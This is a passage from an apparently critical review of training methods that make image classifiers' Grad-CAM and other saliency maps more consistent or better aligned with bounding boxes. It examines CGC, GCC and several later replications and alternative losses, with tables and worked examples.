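| Birds | 1 | 13.7 | 15.8 | 55.54 | 61.63 |
| Birds | 5 | 51.7 | 55.2 | 57.60 | 63.55 |
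| Birds | 10 | 66.4 | 68.4 | 61.39 | 73.86 |
| Birds | All | 80.09 | 81.49 | 63.71 | 71.08 |
| Cars | 1 | 6.1 | 6.5 | 60.51 | 60.48 |
| Cars | 5 | 34.3 | 36.9 | 64.08 | 62.13 |
| Cars | 10 | 61.1 | 63.0 | 64.31 | 64.63 |
| Cars | All | 89.71 | 90.28 | 65.58 | 69.04 |

With few training images, accuracy rose modestly in every comparison, from 0.2 points for flowers with 5 or 10 images per class to 3.5 points for birds with 5. The paper's text reports a gain of four points for birds with both 5 and 10 images, but its table shows 3.5 and 2.0. These comparisons are among the best controlled in the paper, because both methods started from an ordinary pretrained network and used the same random seeds.

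Heat in the box fell slightly for cars with one image per class, and by almost two points with five. Pillai and colleagues suggest that an inaccurate network produces noisy maps, which makes the score less reliable. This can't fully explain the drop, because the bird network with one image per class was right only about 15 percent of the time, yet its score rose by six points, while the car network with five images was right more than twice as often and its score fell. Comparisons within the table are also harder to interpret because the weight λ was 0.8 with few images and 0.25 with all of them. This difference may be why the bird maps had more heat in the box with 10 images per class than with the full training set.

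CGC doesn't need labels, so Pillai and colleagues also tested it with labels for only 1 percent of ImageNet's training images. They started from a ResNet-50 pretrained without labels, then trained one version on the labeled images alone and another with CGC also applied to the remaining 99 percent. With CGC, accuracy rose from 54.00 to 55.18 percent, but heat in the box rose only from 46.08 to 46.76. The released code for this run uses a λ of 0.25 and 50 passes through the data, compared with 0.5 and 90 in the main experiment, and either change may have weakened the effect on the maps.

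Pillai and colleagues believe that CGC improves accuracy by focusing the network on the most distinctive parts of an object. But accuracy also improved when the share of heat in the box barely changed, as in the run with unlabeled images, and when it fell, as with five images per car. Their explanation may still be right, because a map could move to a more distinctive part without changing that share. Another possible explanation is that CGC discourages the network from memorizing a small training set, as many other added losses do. Comparing CGC with a loss that doesn't involve maps would help to separate these explanations.

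### A second explanation method

Pillai and colleagues also scored their ImageNet networks with the contrastive version of Excitation Backprop (cMWP), which they had not used in training. The share of heat in the box was 74.78 percent for the ordinary ResNet-50, 75.08 percent for GCC and 75.50 percent for CGC. They present this as evidence that the improvement generalizes to another method. Both methods did raise the share, but CGC's gain was 0.72 points, compared with 16.98 points when scored with Grad-CAM.

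Most of the gain may be specific to Grad-CAM, because CGC may have changed the quantities that Grad-CAM combines more than it changed the evidence the network uses. The AlexNet results support this interpretation, since the gain there was largest under the formula used in training.

Alternatively, cMWP may have had less room to improve. Its maps for the ordinary network already had more heat in the box than Grad-CAM's maps had after CGC. The limit of 100 percent alone doesn't explain the difference, because CGC removed about 38 percent of the heat that Grad-CAM had placed outside the box but only 3 percent of the heat that cMWP had placed there. The practical limit may be lower, because a smooth map of a small object spills over the edges of the box. If cMWP's maps could have at most 76 percent of their heat in the box on average, for example, then CGC achieved more than half of the possible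 gain. Pillai and colleagues don't estimate this limit.

Lack of room for improvement would mean that the ordinary network already relied mostly on the object. CGC would then have improved Grad-CAM's description of the network's evidence more than the evidence itself. This would be better news for people who use Grad-CAM, since the maps would have become more accurate.

cMWP alone cannot support either reading, because it is not a reliable measure of what a network uses. Selvaraju and colleagues compared saliency maps with the effects of covering parts of an image, and found a rank correlation of 0.220 for cMWP and 0.254 for Grad-CAM. The evidence a network uses could therefore change without much effect on its cMWP maps.

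In the GCC paper, Pillai and Pirsiavash tested transfer by training a ResNet-18 on COCO's everyday scenes, starting from a network already trained on ImageNet with GCC. GCC raised the share of heat on the object from 29.15 to 29.95 percent with Grad-CAM and from 32.23 to 34.44 percent with cMWP. The gain was larger with cMWP, which training hadn't used. With FullGrad, which adds up gradient information from every layer, the share rose from 13.38 to 13.71 percent, and the pointing game score rose from 59.9 to 64.9 percent.

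GCC's improvement on distractors transferred from Grad-CAM to one of the two other methods. The share of heat on distractors fell from 29.27 to 28.35 percent with Grad-CAM and from 73.83 to 73.46 percent with FullGrad, but with cMWP it was 74.89 percent before GCC and 74.90 after. A method that ignored the class would score about 75 percent on these composites, so cMWP may not have been able to detect an improvement. These results are some evidence that such gains can transfer, but Grad-CAM's own gain was too small to allow much comparison.

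For CGC, a cMWP test on UnRel would be more informative than the one on ImageNet. CGC raised the Grad-CAM score on UnRel by 22.5 points. If the ordinary network's cMWP score were low on those images and CGC still barely changed it, lack of room for improvement could no longer explain why CGC improves the cMWP score so much less than the Grad-CAM score.

### How much accuracy did CGC cost?

What consistency training achieved depends on whether networks trained without it are a fair comparison. Pillai and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet with several values of λ, the weight of the consistency loss, and the results don't look as though raising λ gradually worsened classification.

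| λ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.76 | 66.97 | 66.90 | 65.14 | 66.37 | 65.89 |
| Heat in box | 54.47 | 56.18 | 61.97 | 66.19 | 65.83 | 52.60 |

Accuracy fell by 2.79 points when the consistency loss had a weight of λ = 0.01, and by only another 0.60 when the weight was a hundred times larger. If the loss caused most of the drop, one would expect a much smaller drop at the lower weight. It seems more likely that the network at λ = 0 also differed from all the others in some other way.

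One possible cause is a difference in data augmentation. Pillai and colleagues describe computing the classification loss on each image before the random transformation, and using the transformed copy only to compute its Grad-CAM map. The ordinary network trained on transformed images. If the CGC networks learned to classify only from unaltered images, they would have lost some of the benefit of augmentation at every λ above zero.

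Another possibility is that the group didn't train the ordinary networks. The paper describes its baselines as trained from scratch with the standard loss, but their accuracies match those of networks anyone can download with PyTorch, the software the group used. PyTorch's *resnet50* page lists 76.13 percent for its original ResNet-50, the same as the baseline in both papers, and its *resnet18* page lists 69.758 percent, which rounds to the 69.76 in the CGC paper. One hundredth of a percentage point is five of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, so two retrained networks would be unlikely to both match this closely.

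The instructions released with CGC support this suspicion. For the insertion test, they load the CGC network from a saved file but run the ordinary network with an option called "pretrained", which normally means the published weights. GCC's AlexNet baseline, at 56.51 percent, is also very close to the 56.522 percent that PyTorch lists. Its ResNet-18 baseline, at 69.43 percent, is not very close to PyTorch's figure, so Pillai and Pirsiavash probably trained that network themselves.

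Downloaded baselines would make the accuracy comparison less certain, because the gap would reflect any unintended differences in training as well as the effect of the loss. Training differences can have a large effect on accuracy. *ResNet strikes back* (2021) reports that published ResNet-50 accuracies range from 75.2 to 79.5 percent, and PyTorch now also offers a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe that reaches 80.858 percent. In a forum thread, *Testing accuracy gap when training a resnet50 on ImageNet from scratch*, a user reported 73.12 percent after following nearly the same recipe as PyTorch's public example. The user later suspected that the training had processed 1,024 images per step instead of 256.

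Pillai and colleagues used 256 images per step and other conventional settings, so their set-up probably didn't lower accuracy by three points. But the reported drop from CGC on ResNet-50 is only 1.53 points, and a modest difference in training could account for much of that drop or hide a larger one. Training a network with the same code and λ set to zero would show how much CGC itself lowers accuracy.

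This problem affects the gains in heat inside the box less. The two ResNet-18 baselines, with accuracies of 69.43 and 69.76 percent, had almost the same share of heat in the box, at 54.36 and 54.47 percent. That share also rose from 56.18 percent at λ = 0.01 to 65.83 percent at λ = 1.0, a comparison that doesn't involve the baseline. This 9.65-point increase is most of the 11.4-point gain reported for ResNet-18. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because the paper reports no repeated runs on ImageNet and the group appears to have chosen λ using the same images as in its main results.

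### The assumption that Grad-CAM is right

Pillai and colleagues say they assume Grad-CAM is a "truthful" interpretation method. They chose it because it passes Adebayo and colleagues' weight-randomization check and because software can differentiate it during training. A method can pass that check without being truthful, but the assumption is safer for their ResNets because Grad-CAM's averaging causes no error at the last layer.

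The assumption matters most when they interpret individual photographs. In one, the ordinary network's map for "volleyball" highlights the players' arms, while the CGC network's map highlights the ball. They conclude that CGC reduced the network's reliance on a spurious cue. Pillai and Pirsiavash draw a similar conclusion from a GCC map for "harp" that no longer highlights the musician's hand. Neither group covered the arms or the hand to see whether the scores changed. If covering the arms lowered the "volleyball" score as much in the CGC network as in the ordinary one, the CGC network would still be relying on them, even though its map doesn't highlight them.

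Pillai and colleagues also show cases they consider failures. For "dogsled", the ordinary map highlights the sled and the CGC map highlights a dog. In a picture of a Mercedes, the CGC map highlights the company's logo on a building instead of the car, and in an aircraft picture it highlights the trail of smoke. They acknowledge that the logo is a valid clue to the make of the car. The map may therefore correctly explain a network that relies on the building's logo, a shortcut that CGC's positive pairs don't discourage.

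The paper lists extra computation as a limitation and warns that a network trained with CGC can still learn biases from its training data. It also warns that Grad-CAM can be unreliable, because the evidence for a wrong prediction may look identical to the evidence for a correct one. CGC doesn't address this, since it rewards consistent maps for wrong predictions too.

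## Do the gains hold up in later tests?

At least three groups besides CGC's developers have tested it, with mixed results. They tried it on brain scans, on photographs from unfamiliar places and on vision transformers. Grad-CAM heat moved toward the tumors in the brain scans, and vision transformers trained with CGC handled corrupted images better, but insertion scores fell in every test except the one on brain scans. None of the groups repeated the original ImageNet experiment, in which CGC raised the share of a ResNet-50's Grad-CAM heat inside the object's bounding box by 17 percentage points. Two of the groups were comparing CGC with their own method, so they had less reason to tune it carefully.

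### Brain scans

Akter and colleagues stayed closest to the original method. They trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three types of brain tumor (meningioma, glioma and pituitary tumors) and compared ordinary training with CGC, using Grad-CAM at the last layer. The dataset has 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, and radiologists outlined the tumor in each slice. Slices from the same patient can look very similar, so testing a network on patients it had seen in training would make the test easier. The group therefore split the data by patient into five folds and used each fold once as the test set.

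CGC moved the maps toward the tumors. The pointing game score rose from 27.24 to 36.02 percent, and the share of heat inside the tumor rose from 11.17 to 18.01 percent. Both scores rose for all three tumor types. These gains are larger than the standard deviations across folds, which were about 4 points for the pointing game and at most 2.7 for the share of heat. Accuracy rose from 93.63 to 94.87 percent, but this difference is smaller than the standard deviation, and Akter and colleagues don't count it as an improvement.

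The pointing game result adds to the original evidence, because GCC had barely moved the hottest point on ImageNet and Pillai and colleagues' main results for CGC didn't include this score. On the brain scans, CGC moved the hottest point as well as the weaker parts of the heatmap. But the study doesn't give the average tumor size or the score for always guessing the center, so it is unclear how far either network scored above chance.

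Most of the heat was still outside the tumor after CGC, especially for pituitary tumors. Both networks classified about 94 percent of these correctly, but the pointing game score rose only from 7.13 to 12.67 percent and the share of heat inside the tumor from 3.21 to 5.11 percent. Some of the heat falls outside because the grid is coarse. The scans were 384 pixels wide, so the last layer of a ResNet-50 has a 12 by 12 grid, with each cell covering 32 by 32 pixels. If a tumor exactly filled one cell and only that cell was hot, bilinear enlargement would leave 56 percent of the heat inside the tumor. The peak would still be inside the tumor, but the CGC network's peak missed the pituitary tumor about seven times in eight.

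These maps might correctly show what the network uses, because the dataset has known shortcuts. Akter and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Wallis and Buvat, which found that information outside the tumor is enough to predict its type. Some of the cues come from anatomy and from how people chose a representative slice. For example, pituitary tumors grow at the base of the brain, so a slice that shows one also shows the surrounding anatomy, and a network could learn to recognize that and ignore the tumor. As with the logo in the horse pictures, CGC's positive pairs wouldn't discourage this.

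Researchers could easily check this by using the radiologists' outlines to cover the tumors and testing whether the networks still identified the pituitary cases. If accuracy stayed near 94 percent, the maps that highlight the tumor more would be less faithful than the ones they replaced. Akter and colleagues don't report such a test or claim that either network relies on the tumor.

They also don't report a numerical score for transformation consistency. They show a few scans with their mirror images, and the CGC maps look more alike in these examples, but they acknowledge that this doesn't measure consistency. All the runs used the same random seed, so the five folds show how results vary between groups of patients but not between training runs.

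### What happens to a damaged scan

The faithfulness tests showed no clear advantage with or without CGC. With CGC, the insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, the deletion score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and IROF stayed at 0.57. These differences are no larger than the variation between folds, and the scores for each type of tumor vary far more.

| Tumor type | Insertion, ordinary | Insertion, CGC | IROF, ordinary | IROF, CGC | Deletion, ordinary |
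|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meningioma | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Glioma | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Pituitary | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| All | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.36 |

The deletion and IROF scores, which make the pituitary maps look the most faithful in the study, may mostly reflect which tumor class the network predicts when most of the scan is hidden. The three class probabilities must add up to 1 even for a blank image. If a network tends to classify a blank scan as a meningioma, the meningioma probability stays high throughout deletion and starts high in insertion, whatever the map, while the pituitary probability drops as soon as the scan is damaged. The ordinary network's scores fit this pattern. Its insertion score of 0.96 for meningiomas means that the meningioma probability averaged 0.96 over a test that begins with almost none of the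 scan restored.

CGC may have changed this default answer. For meningiomas, insertion fell from 0.96 to 0.90 and deletion fell from 0.69 to 0.41. Both drops would be expected if the network had become less likely to classify a damaged scan as a meningioma. For gliomas, insertion rose from 0.81 to 0.92. The overall deletion score also rose, so it must have risen for gliomas, pituitary tumors or both. All these changes could occur if the CGC network classified damaged scans as gliomas more often, even if the faithfulness of its maps had not changed. Running a blank scan through both networks would test this explanation, and removing regions in random order would show how much of each score depends on the map.

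### Photographs from new places

Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, tested CGC on images from places or collections that the network had not seen in training. They used two datasets. Terra Incognita has about 11,000 camera-trap pictures of animals from four locations, and VLCS has about 25,000 photographs from four existing collections. They trained a ResNet-50, already pretrained on ImageNet, on three of the four locations or collections and tested it on the fourth, holding out each one in turn. They averaged the results over three runs.

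Camera traps are a hard test for a consistency loss. A fixed camera photographs the same branches behind many animals, so a network may learn to use the branches as a clue to the species. Consistent maps wouldn't rule out this shortcut, which stops working at a new location.

With CGC, the average insertion score for Grad-CAM maps fell from 0.584 to 0.298 on Terra Incognita and from 0.819 to 0.632 on VLCS. The score fell on all eight test sets. This contradicts the small improvement that Pillai and colleagues found on ImageNet. A difference in confidence probably doesn't explain the fall, because Li and colleagues rescaled the network's output for the correct class before comparing networks. However, the CGC network may have been worse at handling blurred images, which would lower its insertion score even if its maps were equally good. A deletion test might have helped to show whether the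 maps were worse or the network handled blur poorly, but Li and colleagues didn't report one.

The new locations may not be the cause either. The ordinary network scored 0.778 on Terra Incognita when the test images came from familiar locations, but the paper doesn't give this score for CGC, whose maps may have scored poorly there too. It also doesn't report the weight of the CGC loss in training, which Pillai and colleagues had found to affect their results. Accuracy changed little with CGC, from 46.1 to 47.8 percent on Terra Incognita and from 77.5 to 76.1 percent on VLCS. The figures for ordinary training came from another group's paper, so differences this small may not be due to CGC.

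Li and colleagues' own method, Distributionally Robust Explanations (DRE), enforces a different kind of consistency. It blends two pictures of the same class, such as two coyotes, taken in different locations, and trains the network so that the map of the blended picture matches a blend of the two pictures' maps. Training also penalizes the total heat in the maps, because uniform maps would otherwise meet this requirement. DRE scored 0.644 for insertion on Terra Incognita and 0.840 on VLCS, slightly above ordinary training on both.

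The group also measured how badly each network's maps failed to blend, with ordinary training set to 1. CGC scored 0.387 on Terra Incognita, although it had never trained on blended pictures, and 0.956 on VLCS. On Terra Incognita, the maps became much more consistent by this measure, but their insertion score halved.

But a network can lower this score without learning consistency. On one VLCS test set, the heat penalty alone reduced the score to 0.364, probably because fainter maps differ by smaller amounts, while insertion and accuracy both fell. The paper also gives two conflicting values, 0.229 and 0.773, for the full DRE method on that test set, so its consistency scores need checking before anyone relies on them.

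### Training on a search instead of a heatmap

Jiao and colleagues based their consistency loss on LIMA instead of Grad-CAM. LIMA finds important regions by running the network on parts of the image.

LIMA divides the image into regions and starts from a black canvas. At each step, it tries adding each remaining region and keeps the one with the highest score. The score has three parts:

- the probability of the predicted class when the network sees only the selected regions
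- the network's overall confidence when it sees only those regions
- the drop in the probability of the predicted class when those regions are missing from the full image

In training, the search stops when the selected regions alone give the predicted class a probability of 0.7. The result is a short, ordered list of regions. If the image is flipped horizontally, a region from the top left should appear at the top right and keep its place in the order.

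A network can't learn directly from the list, because a small change in a weight usually leaves the order unchanged. Jiao and colleagues therefore train on the scores behind the order. At step $i$, let $q_i(r)$ be the score after adding region $r$ of the flipped image to the regions already chosen, let $r_i^*$ be the region that should come next, and let $C_i$ be the other regions still available. For a list of $k$ regions, the ranking loss is

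$$L_{\text{rank}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sum_{r \in C_i} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(q_i(r) - q_i(r_i^*) + \delta\big)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} |C_i|}.$$

The loss is zero when the right region beats every alternative by at least the margin δ at every step. Another term penalizes the network if the complete list of flipped regions gives the class a probability below 0.7 plus the margin.

Suppose an image has four regions, and the search finds a dog's head in the top left and then its chest in the bottom left. In the flipped image, the head should come first, at the top right, but it scores 0.50 there, while the other regions score 0.55, 0.20 and 0.10. With a margin of 0.1, only the region scoring 0.55 adds to the sum, and it adds 0.55 − 0.50 + 0.1 = 0.15. At the next step, the chest scores 0.70 and the two remaining regions score 0.65 and 0.40. The region scoring 0.65 adds 0.05. There were five comparisons,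 so the ranking loss is 0.20/5 = 0.04. If the head and chest together give "dog" a probability of 0.66, the further term adds 0.7 − 0.66 + 0.1 = 0.14.

The search's result is a useful target only if it is sensible, so the method starts from a pretrained network. It also applies the loss only when the selected regions are small and the network classifies the original image correctly and confidently.

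This loss needs less memory than a loss on Grad-CAM maps because it doesn't require gradients of gradients. Training the vision transformer ViT-B on ImageNet with it took 38.9 gigabytes, compared with 64.2 for CGC and 33.7 for ordinary training. A pass through the data took 5.4 hours with either consistency loss and 2.6 hours without one. However, Jiao and colleagues applied their loss in only one of every 20 training steps, so the equal times don't mean that the two losses take equally long each time they are applied.

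### Results on vision transformers

Jiao and colleagues compared their loss with GCC and CGC on two sizes of vision transformer. They replaced Grad-CAM in the older losses with Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based method for transformers. The table gives their results on 100 ImageNet classes, with accuracy in percent. Stability measures how well the selected regions match before and after a flip.

| Network | Training | Accuracy | Stability | Insertion | Deletion |
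|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Ordinary | 93.60 | 0.14 | 0.4496 | 0.1363 |
| ViT-B/16 | GCC | 91.94 | 0.14 | 0.4269 | 0.1002 |
| ViT-B/16 | CGC | 92.60 | 0.13 | 0.4095 | 0.3127 |
| ViT-B/16 | Region search | 93.32 | 0.27 | 0.6840 | 0.0515 |
| ViT-L/16 | Ordinary | 92.18 | 0.15 | 0.4308 | 0.1396 |
| ViT-L/16 | GCC | 89.78 | 0.15 | 0.3910 | 0.0855 |
| ViT-L/16 | CGC | 90.08 | 0.13 | 0.3858 | 0.1264 |
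| ViT-L/16 | Region search | 91.91 | 0.23 | 0.5494 | 0.0214 |

On these scores, CGC's only benefit was a slightly better deletion score on the larger network. The new loss did better than both other methods on every measure and reduced accuracy by less than 0.3 points.

The comparison was uneven, though. For every loss, a pretrained network was trained for only two passes through the data, whereas the original CGC networks had 90. The initial learning rate for GCC and CGC was four times that for the new loss, which may have disturbed the pretrained networks more and could explain some of GCC and CGC's lower accuracy. The CGC loss was also given a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.5 in the original ResNet-50 experiment.

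The scoring also favors the new loss. Jiao and colleagues used LIMA to compute the stability, insertion and deletion scores for every network, including those trained on Grad-ECLIP maps. For insertion, they ran LIMA's search from a black canvas and recorded the probability of the predicted class as the search added regions. Their loss trains the network to give that class a high probability from a few regions on black, which is what the test measures. In their retraining experiments, Hooker and colleagues showed that training on such images can matter a great deal.

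Familiarity with black canvases doesn't explain the deletion scores, because a network that tolerated missing regions better should have done worse on deletion. The new network recognized an object from fewer regions and stopped recognizing it sooner when those regions were removed, so it seems to rely on a smaller part of the image. This evidence is more convincing than a change in Grad-CAM heatmaps because the scores come from the network's output on altered images. But because LIMA searches again for each network, a better score may reflect a change in the network rather than a more faithful explanation method.

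### Smaller regions and higher stability

The stability score depends on the size of the regions as well as how well they match. It is the overlap (IoU) between the regions for the original and flipped images, after aligning them. If the regions together cover more than two thirds of the image, the score is multiplied by the share of the image they leave uncovered.

On ViT-B/16, the new loss shrank the average region from 55 to 31 percent of the image. Smaller regions alone could more than double the stability score, even if flipping the image moved them at random. Two regions that each cover 55 percent of the image, in unrelated positions, would share about 30 percent of it and together cover 80 percent. Their overlap would be 0.38, which the penalty reduces to 0.08. Two unrelated regions of 31 percent would share only 10 percent and together cover 52 percent, so their overlap would be 0.18,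 with no penalty.

The actual score of 0.27 is above this chance level, but the margin depends on the true size of the regions. Elsewhere in the paper, Jiao and colleagues give average sizes of 24 and 37 percent for what seems to be the same network, which would put the chance level at 0.14 and 0.23 respectively. Reporting the overlap for randomly placed regions of the same size would show how much of the improvement came from consistency.

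Region size also affects the paper's version of the pointing game, which counts a hit whenever LIMA's region overlaps the object's box at all. A large region therefore almost always counts as a hit. In a comparison of search scores, the variant with the highest pointing game score, 0.922, selected regions that covered 81 percent of the image on average and had a stability of only 0.05.

Grad-ECLIP provides a test that doesn't use LIMA, although the test favors GCC and CGC because they were trained on Grad-ECLIP maps. On ViT-B/16, CGC lowered the energy pointing game score from 0.740 to 0.640, while the new loss raised it slightly to 0.750. On ViT-L/16, CGC raised the score from 0.448 to 0.506, slightly more than the new loss did. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the new loss's improvement carries over only partly to Grad-ECLIP.

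CGC's drop of 10 points on ViT-B/16 is surprising, given its large gain on a ResNet-50. The loss may work less well on transformers, or the two-pass training may not have suited it. We can't tell whether CGC made the Grad-ECLIP maps more consistent here, because the paper doesn't report how closely they followed a flip of the image. If it didn't, the training failed at its immediate aim. If the maps did become more consistent while LIMA's regions did not, that would be good evidence that consistent maps can hide changes in what a network uses.

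### Robustness to changed images

The best evidence for CGC in these later studies comes from robustness tests. Jiao and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and tested it on several collections of altered or unusual images. ImageNet-C adds corruptions such as noise and blur, ImageNet-P measures how much predictions change under small perturbations, and ObjectNet shows objects in unusual poses and settings. The ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P columns show errors, so lower is better.

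| Training | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-P error | ObjectNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network | 81.44 | 40.86 | 19.51 | 36.13 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 82.15 | 42.03 | 19.40 | 36.55 |
| GCC | 82.51 | 39.78 | 18.03 | 38.78 |
| CGC | 82.50 | 38.98 | 17.38 | 39.12 |
| Region search | 82.58 | 38.75 | 17.36 | 40.87 |

CGC did better than ordinary fine-tuning on all 11 collections in the paper's full comparison. It achieved most of the new loss's improvement over that baseline on ImageNet-C and nearly all of it on ImageNet-P. These results suggest that a loss on gradient-based maps changes more than the maps. CGC may have made the network's predictions more robust even though its maps scored no better. But CGC also processes extra transformed copies of each image, which could explain part of the gain, and the paper reports no repeated runs to show how much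 the scores vary.

Jiao and colleagues argue that GCC and CGC can leave predictions sensitive to rotations and similar changes, but they do not test this directly. They compare accuracy on cropped, rotated, warped and rescaled images only between ordinary networks and networks trained with their new loss. On a ResNet-50, the new loss raised average accuracy on these images by 0.55 points, with gains of 0.69 for rotation and 0.03 for cropping. On ConvNeXt-B, another convolutional network, the average gain was 0.33 points, but accuracy fell slightly on cropped and rotated images.

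According to the text, a table shows the new loss outperforming its rivals on transformed images with ViT-B, but that table has no such results. The draft also contains notes that the group evidently meant to resolve before publication. One reads, "The ImageNet-P metric name must be inserted after it is verified." Another is a reminder to supply numbers supporting a claim about transformed images. A finished version might fill these gaps, but this draft lacks the comparison with CGC on rotated and rescaled images.

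### How much of the original claim survives

Pillai and colleagues claimed that CGC makes Grad-CAM maps more consistent and better aligned with human annotations, with little loss of accuracy. The brain-scan study supports the claim about annotations most directly, because it used the same architecture and saliency method. It also extends that claim to a new kind of image and to precise outlines instead of boxes. It can't show whether the improvement would appear with another saliency method, and on ImageNet most of the improvement did not appear when the method was changed.

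Researchers outside the original group have hardly tested the claim about consistency. No later study reports the simplest measure, the similarity between a flipped Grad-CAM map and the map of the flipped image. Li and colleagues measured how maps blend, and Jiao and colleagues measured how LIMA's regions flip, but neither result shows whether CGC succeeded at the task it was trained for.

The insertion results are the most worrying for anyone hoping to get better explanations from CGC. Insertion was the only faithfulness test in the original paper's main results, and later tests found lower insertion scores with CGC on Terra Incognita, VLCS and both vision transformers. The drop on Terra Incognita was eight times the original improvement of 0.036. These studies changed the data, the training settings or the saliency method, so they don't refute the ImageNet result, but they make it unsafe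 to assume that training with CGC will give more faithful maps on a new task.

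## Does training with bounding boxes work better?

CGC takes its target from the network's own maps, so its loss contains no information about where the evidence should be. In model guidance, also called explanation-guided learning, people mark the relevant part of each image, usually with a box or an outline, and the loss penalizes heat outside it. This can discourage a network from relying on a watermark beside a horse, which CGC's positive pairs can't do. But drawing the boxes takes work, and the network may learn to put its heat inside them without changing what it relies on.

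### Right for the right reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, applied the penalty to input gradients instead of Grad-CAM maps. For each training image $n$, people set $A_{nd} = 1$ for every input value $d$ that should not matter, and 0 for the rest. If $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ and $\theta_i$ are the network's weights, the loss is

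$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_1 \sum_n \sum_d \left( A_{nd} \, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk} \right)^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2 .$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss, and the $\lambda_2$ term is a common penalty on large weights. The new $\lambda_1$ term grows when a small change in a marked pixel would change the log probabilities.

Suppose a network has two classes and the gap between their scores is $2x_1 + 3x_2$, where $x_1$ measures a digit's shape and $x_2$ the shade of an irrelevant gray square. The derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $3(1 - 2p)$, where $p$ is the probability of one of the classes. The penalty is this derivative squared, which is 5.76 at $p = 0.9$. Training can reduce the penalty by shrinking the weight of 3 on $x_2$, which is the aim, or by making the network less confident. With the same weight, the penalty is only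 0.36 at $p = 0.6$, though the classification loss discourages such low confidence.

Ross and colleagues penalized gradients on irrelevant pixels instead of rewarding gradients on relevant ones because nobody knows how large the gradient on a relevant pixel should be. A correct gradient can be near zero when the network is already confident.

The researchers tested the loss on handwritten digits with a small gray square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6 percent of the training images right but only 55 percent of the test images, compared with 96 percent on test digits without squares. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to the level for plain digits. This is good evidence that the network stopped relying on the squares, because accuracy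 is measured without a saliency map.

### Four losses for a bounding box

The digits were small and the shortcut was artificial. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, from the group behind the DiFull test, moved to photographs from PASCAL VOC and COCO. They added a localization loss to the classification loss and compared four versions of it. Let $M$ be 1 inside the box and 0 outside, $A^+$ the positive part of the map, $\hat{A}$ the map divided by its largest absolute value, and $\hat{A}^+$ the positive part divided by its maximum. On a grid of $H$ by $W$ cells, the losses are

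$$\begin{aligned}
L_1 &= \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{i,j} \left| M_{ij} - \hat{A}^+_{ij} \right| \\
\text{PPCE} &= -\frac{1}{\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}} \sum_{i,j} M_{ij} \log \hat{A}^+_{ij} \\
\text{RRR*} &= \sum_{i,j} (1 - M_{ij}) \, \hat{A}_{ij}^2 \\
\text{Energy} &= -\frac{\sum_{i,j} M_{ij} A^+_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} A^+_{ij}} .
\end{aligned}$$

PPCE stands for per-pixel cross-entropy. RRR* extends Ross and colleagues' penalty to any differentiable saliency method. Rao and colleagues proposed the Energy loss, which is the negative of the EPG (the share of heat inside the box). The table shows the value of each loss for four maps on a 4 by 4 grid with a box of four cells, where lower is better.

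| Map | L1 | PPCE | RRR* | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 throughout the box, 0 outside | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 in one cell of the box, 0.1 in the other three, 0 outside | 0.17 | 1.73 | 0 | −1 |
| The same box, but 0.1 in every cell outside | 0.24 | 1.73 | 0.12 | −0.52 |
| 1 everywhere | 0.75 | 0 | 12 | −0.25 |

The Energy loss doesn't force the map to fill the box, because moving heat within the box changes neither sum in the fraction. If a network recognizes a bird by its head, the map can stay on the head. L1 and PPCE penalize that map and reward heat on any grass inside the box. PPCE also gives a perfect score to a map that covers the whole image. RRR* squares the values, so it barely penalizes faint heat. In the third map, 48 percent of the heat lies outside the box, but RRR* is only a hundredth of its value for the uniform map.

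### Localization against accuracy

Rao and colleagues used three kinds of ResNet-50, each with its own saliency method. They used input times gradient for the ordinary network and Integrated Gradients for X-DNN, a variant that allows this method to be computed exactly in one backward pass. They used each pixel's contribution to the score for B-cos networks, whose design makes these contributions directly computable. They applied the losses at the input, the last layer and several layers in between. They measured classification by the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of true labels that are predicted.

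On both datasets, the Energy loss gave the best EPG for a given F1, and L1 gave the best overlap (IoU) with the box. This is as expected, since each loss closely resembles the score it improved. With the Energy loss at the input, the best VOC results were an EPG of 71.7 percent and an F1 of 79.4 percent for the B-cos network, compared with 55.8 and 69.0 percent for the ordinary one. All three kinds of network improved at the last layer, where Grad-CAM maps gave much the same results as the other methods.

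Raising EPG usually lowered F1 somewhat. There were exceptions, such as an X-DNN that gained 7.2 points of EPG and 1.4 points of F1. Rao and colleagues point out that the test photographs show the same kinds of scene as the training photographs. If people often appear with bicycles in both, a network that ignores the person loses a useful clue for recognizing the bicycle.

Training with these losses took few boxes. With boxes on only 25 VOC images, 1 percent of the training set, EPG rose by up to 23 points while F1 fell by 0.3. Boxes on 10 percent of the images worked about as well as boxes on all of them. Enlarging the training boxes by up to 50 percent made little difference with the Energy loss, but L1 did much worse, as one would expect from a loss that rewards attributions for filling the added background.

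### Birds on the wrong background

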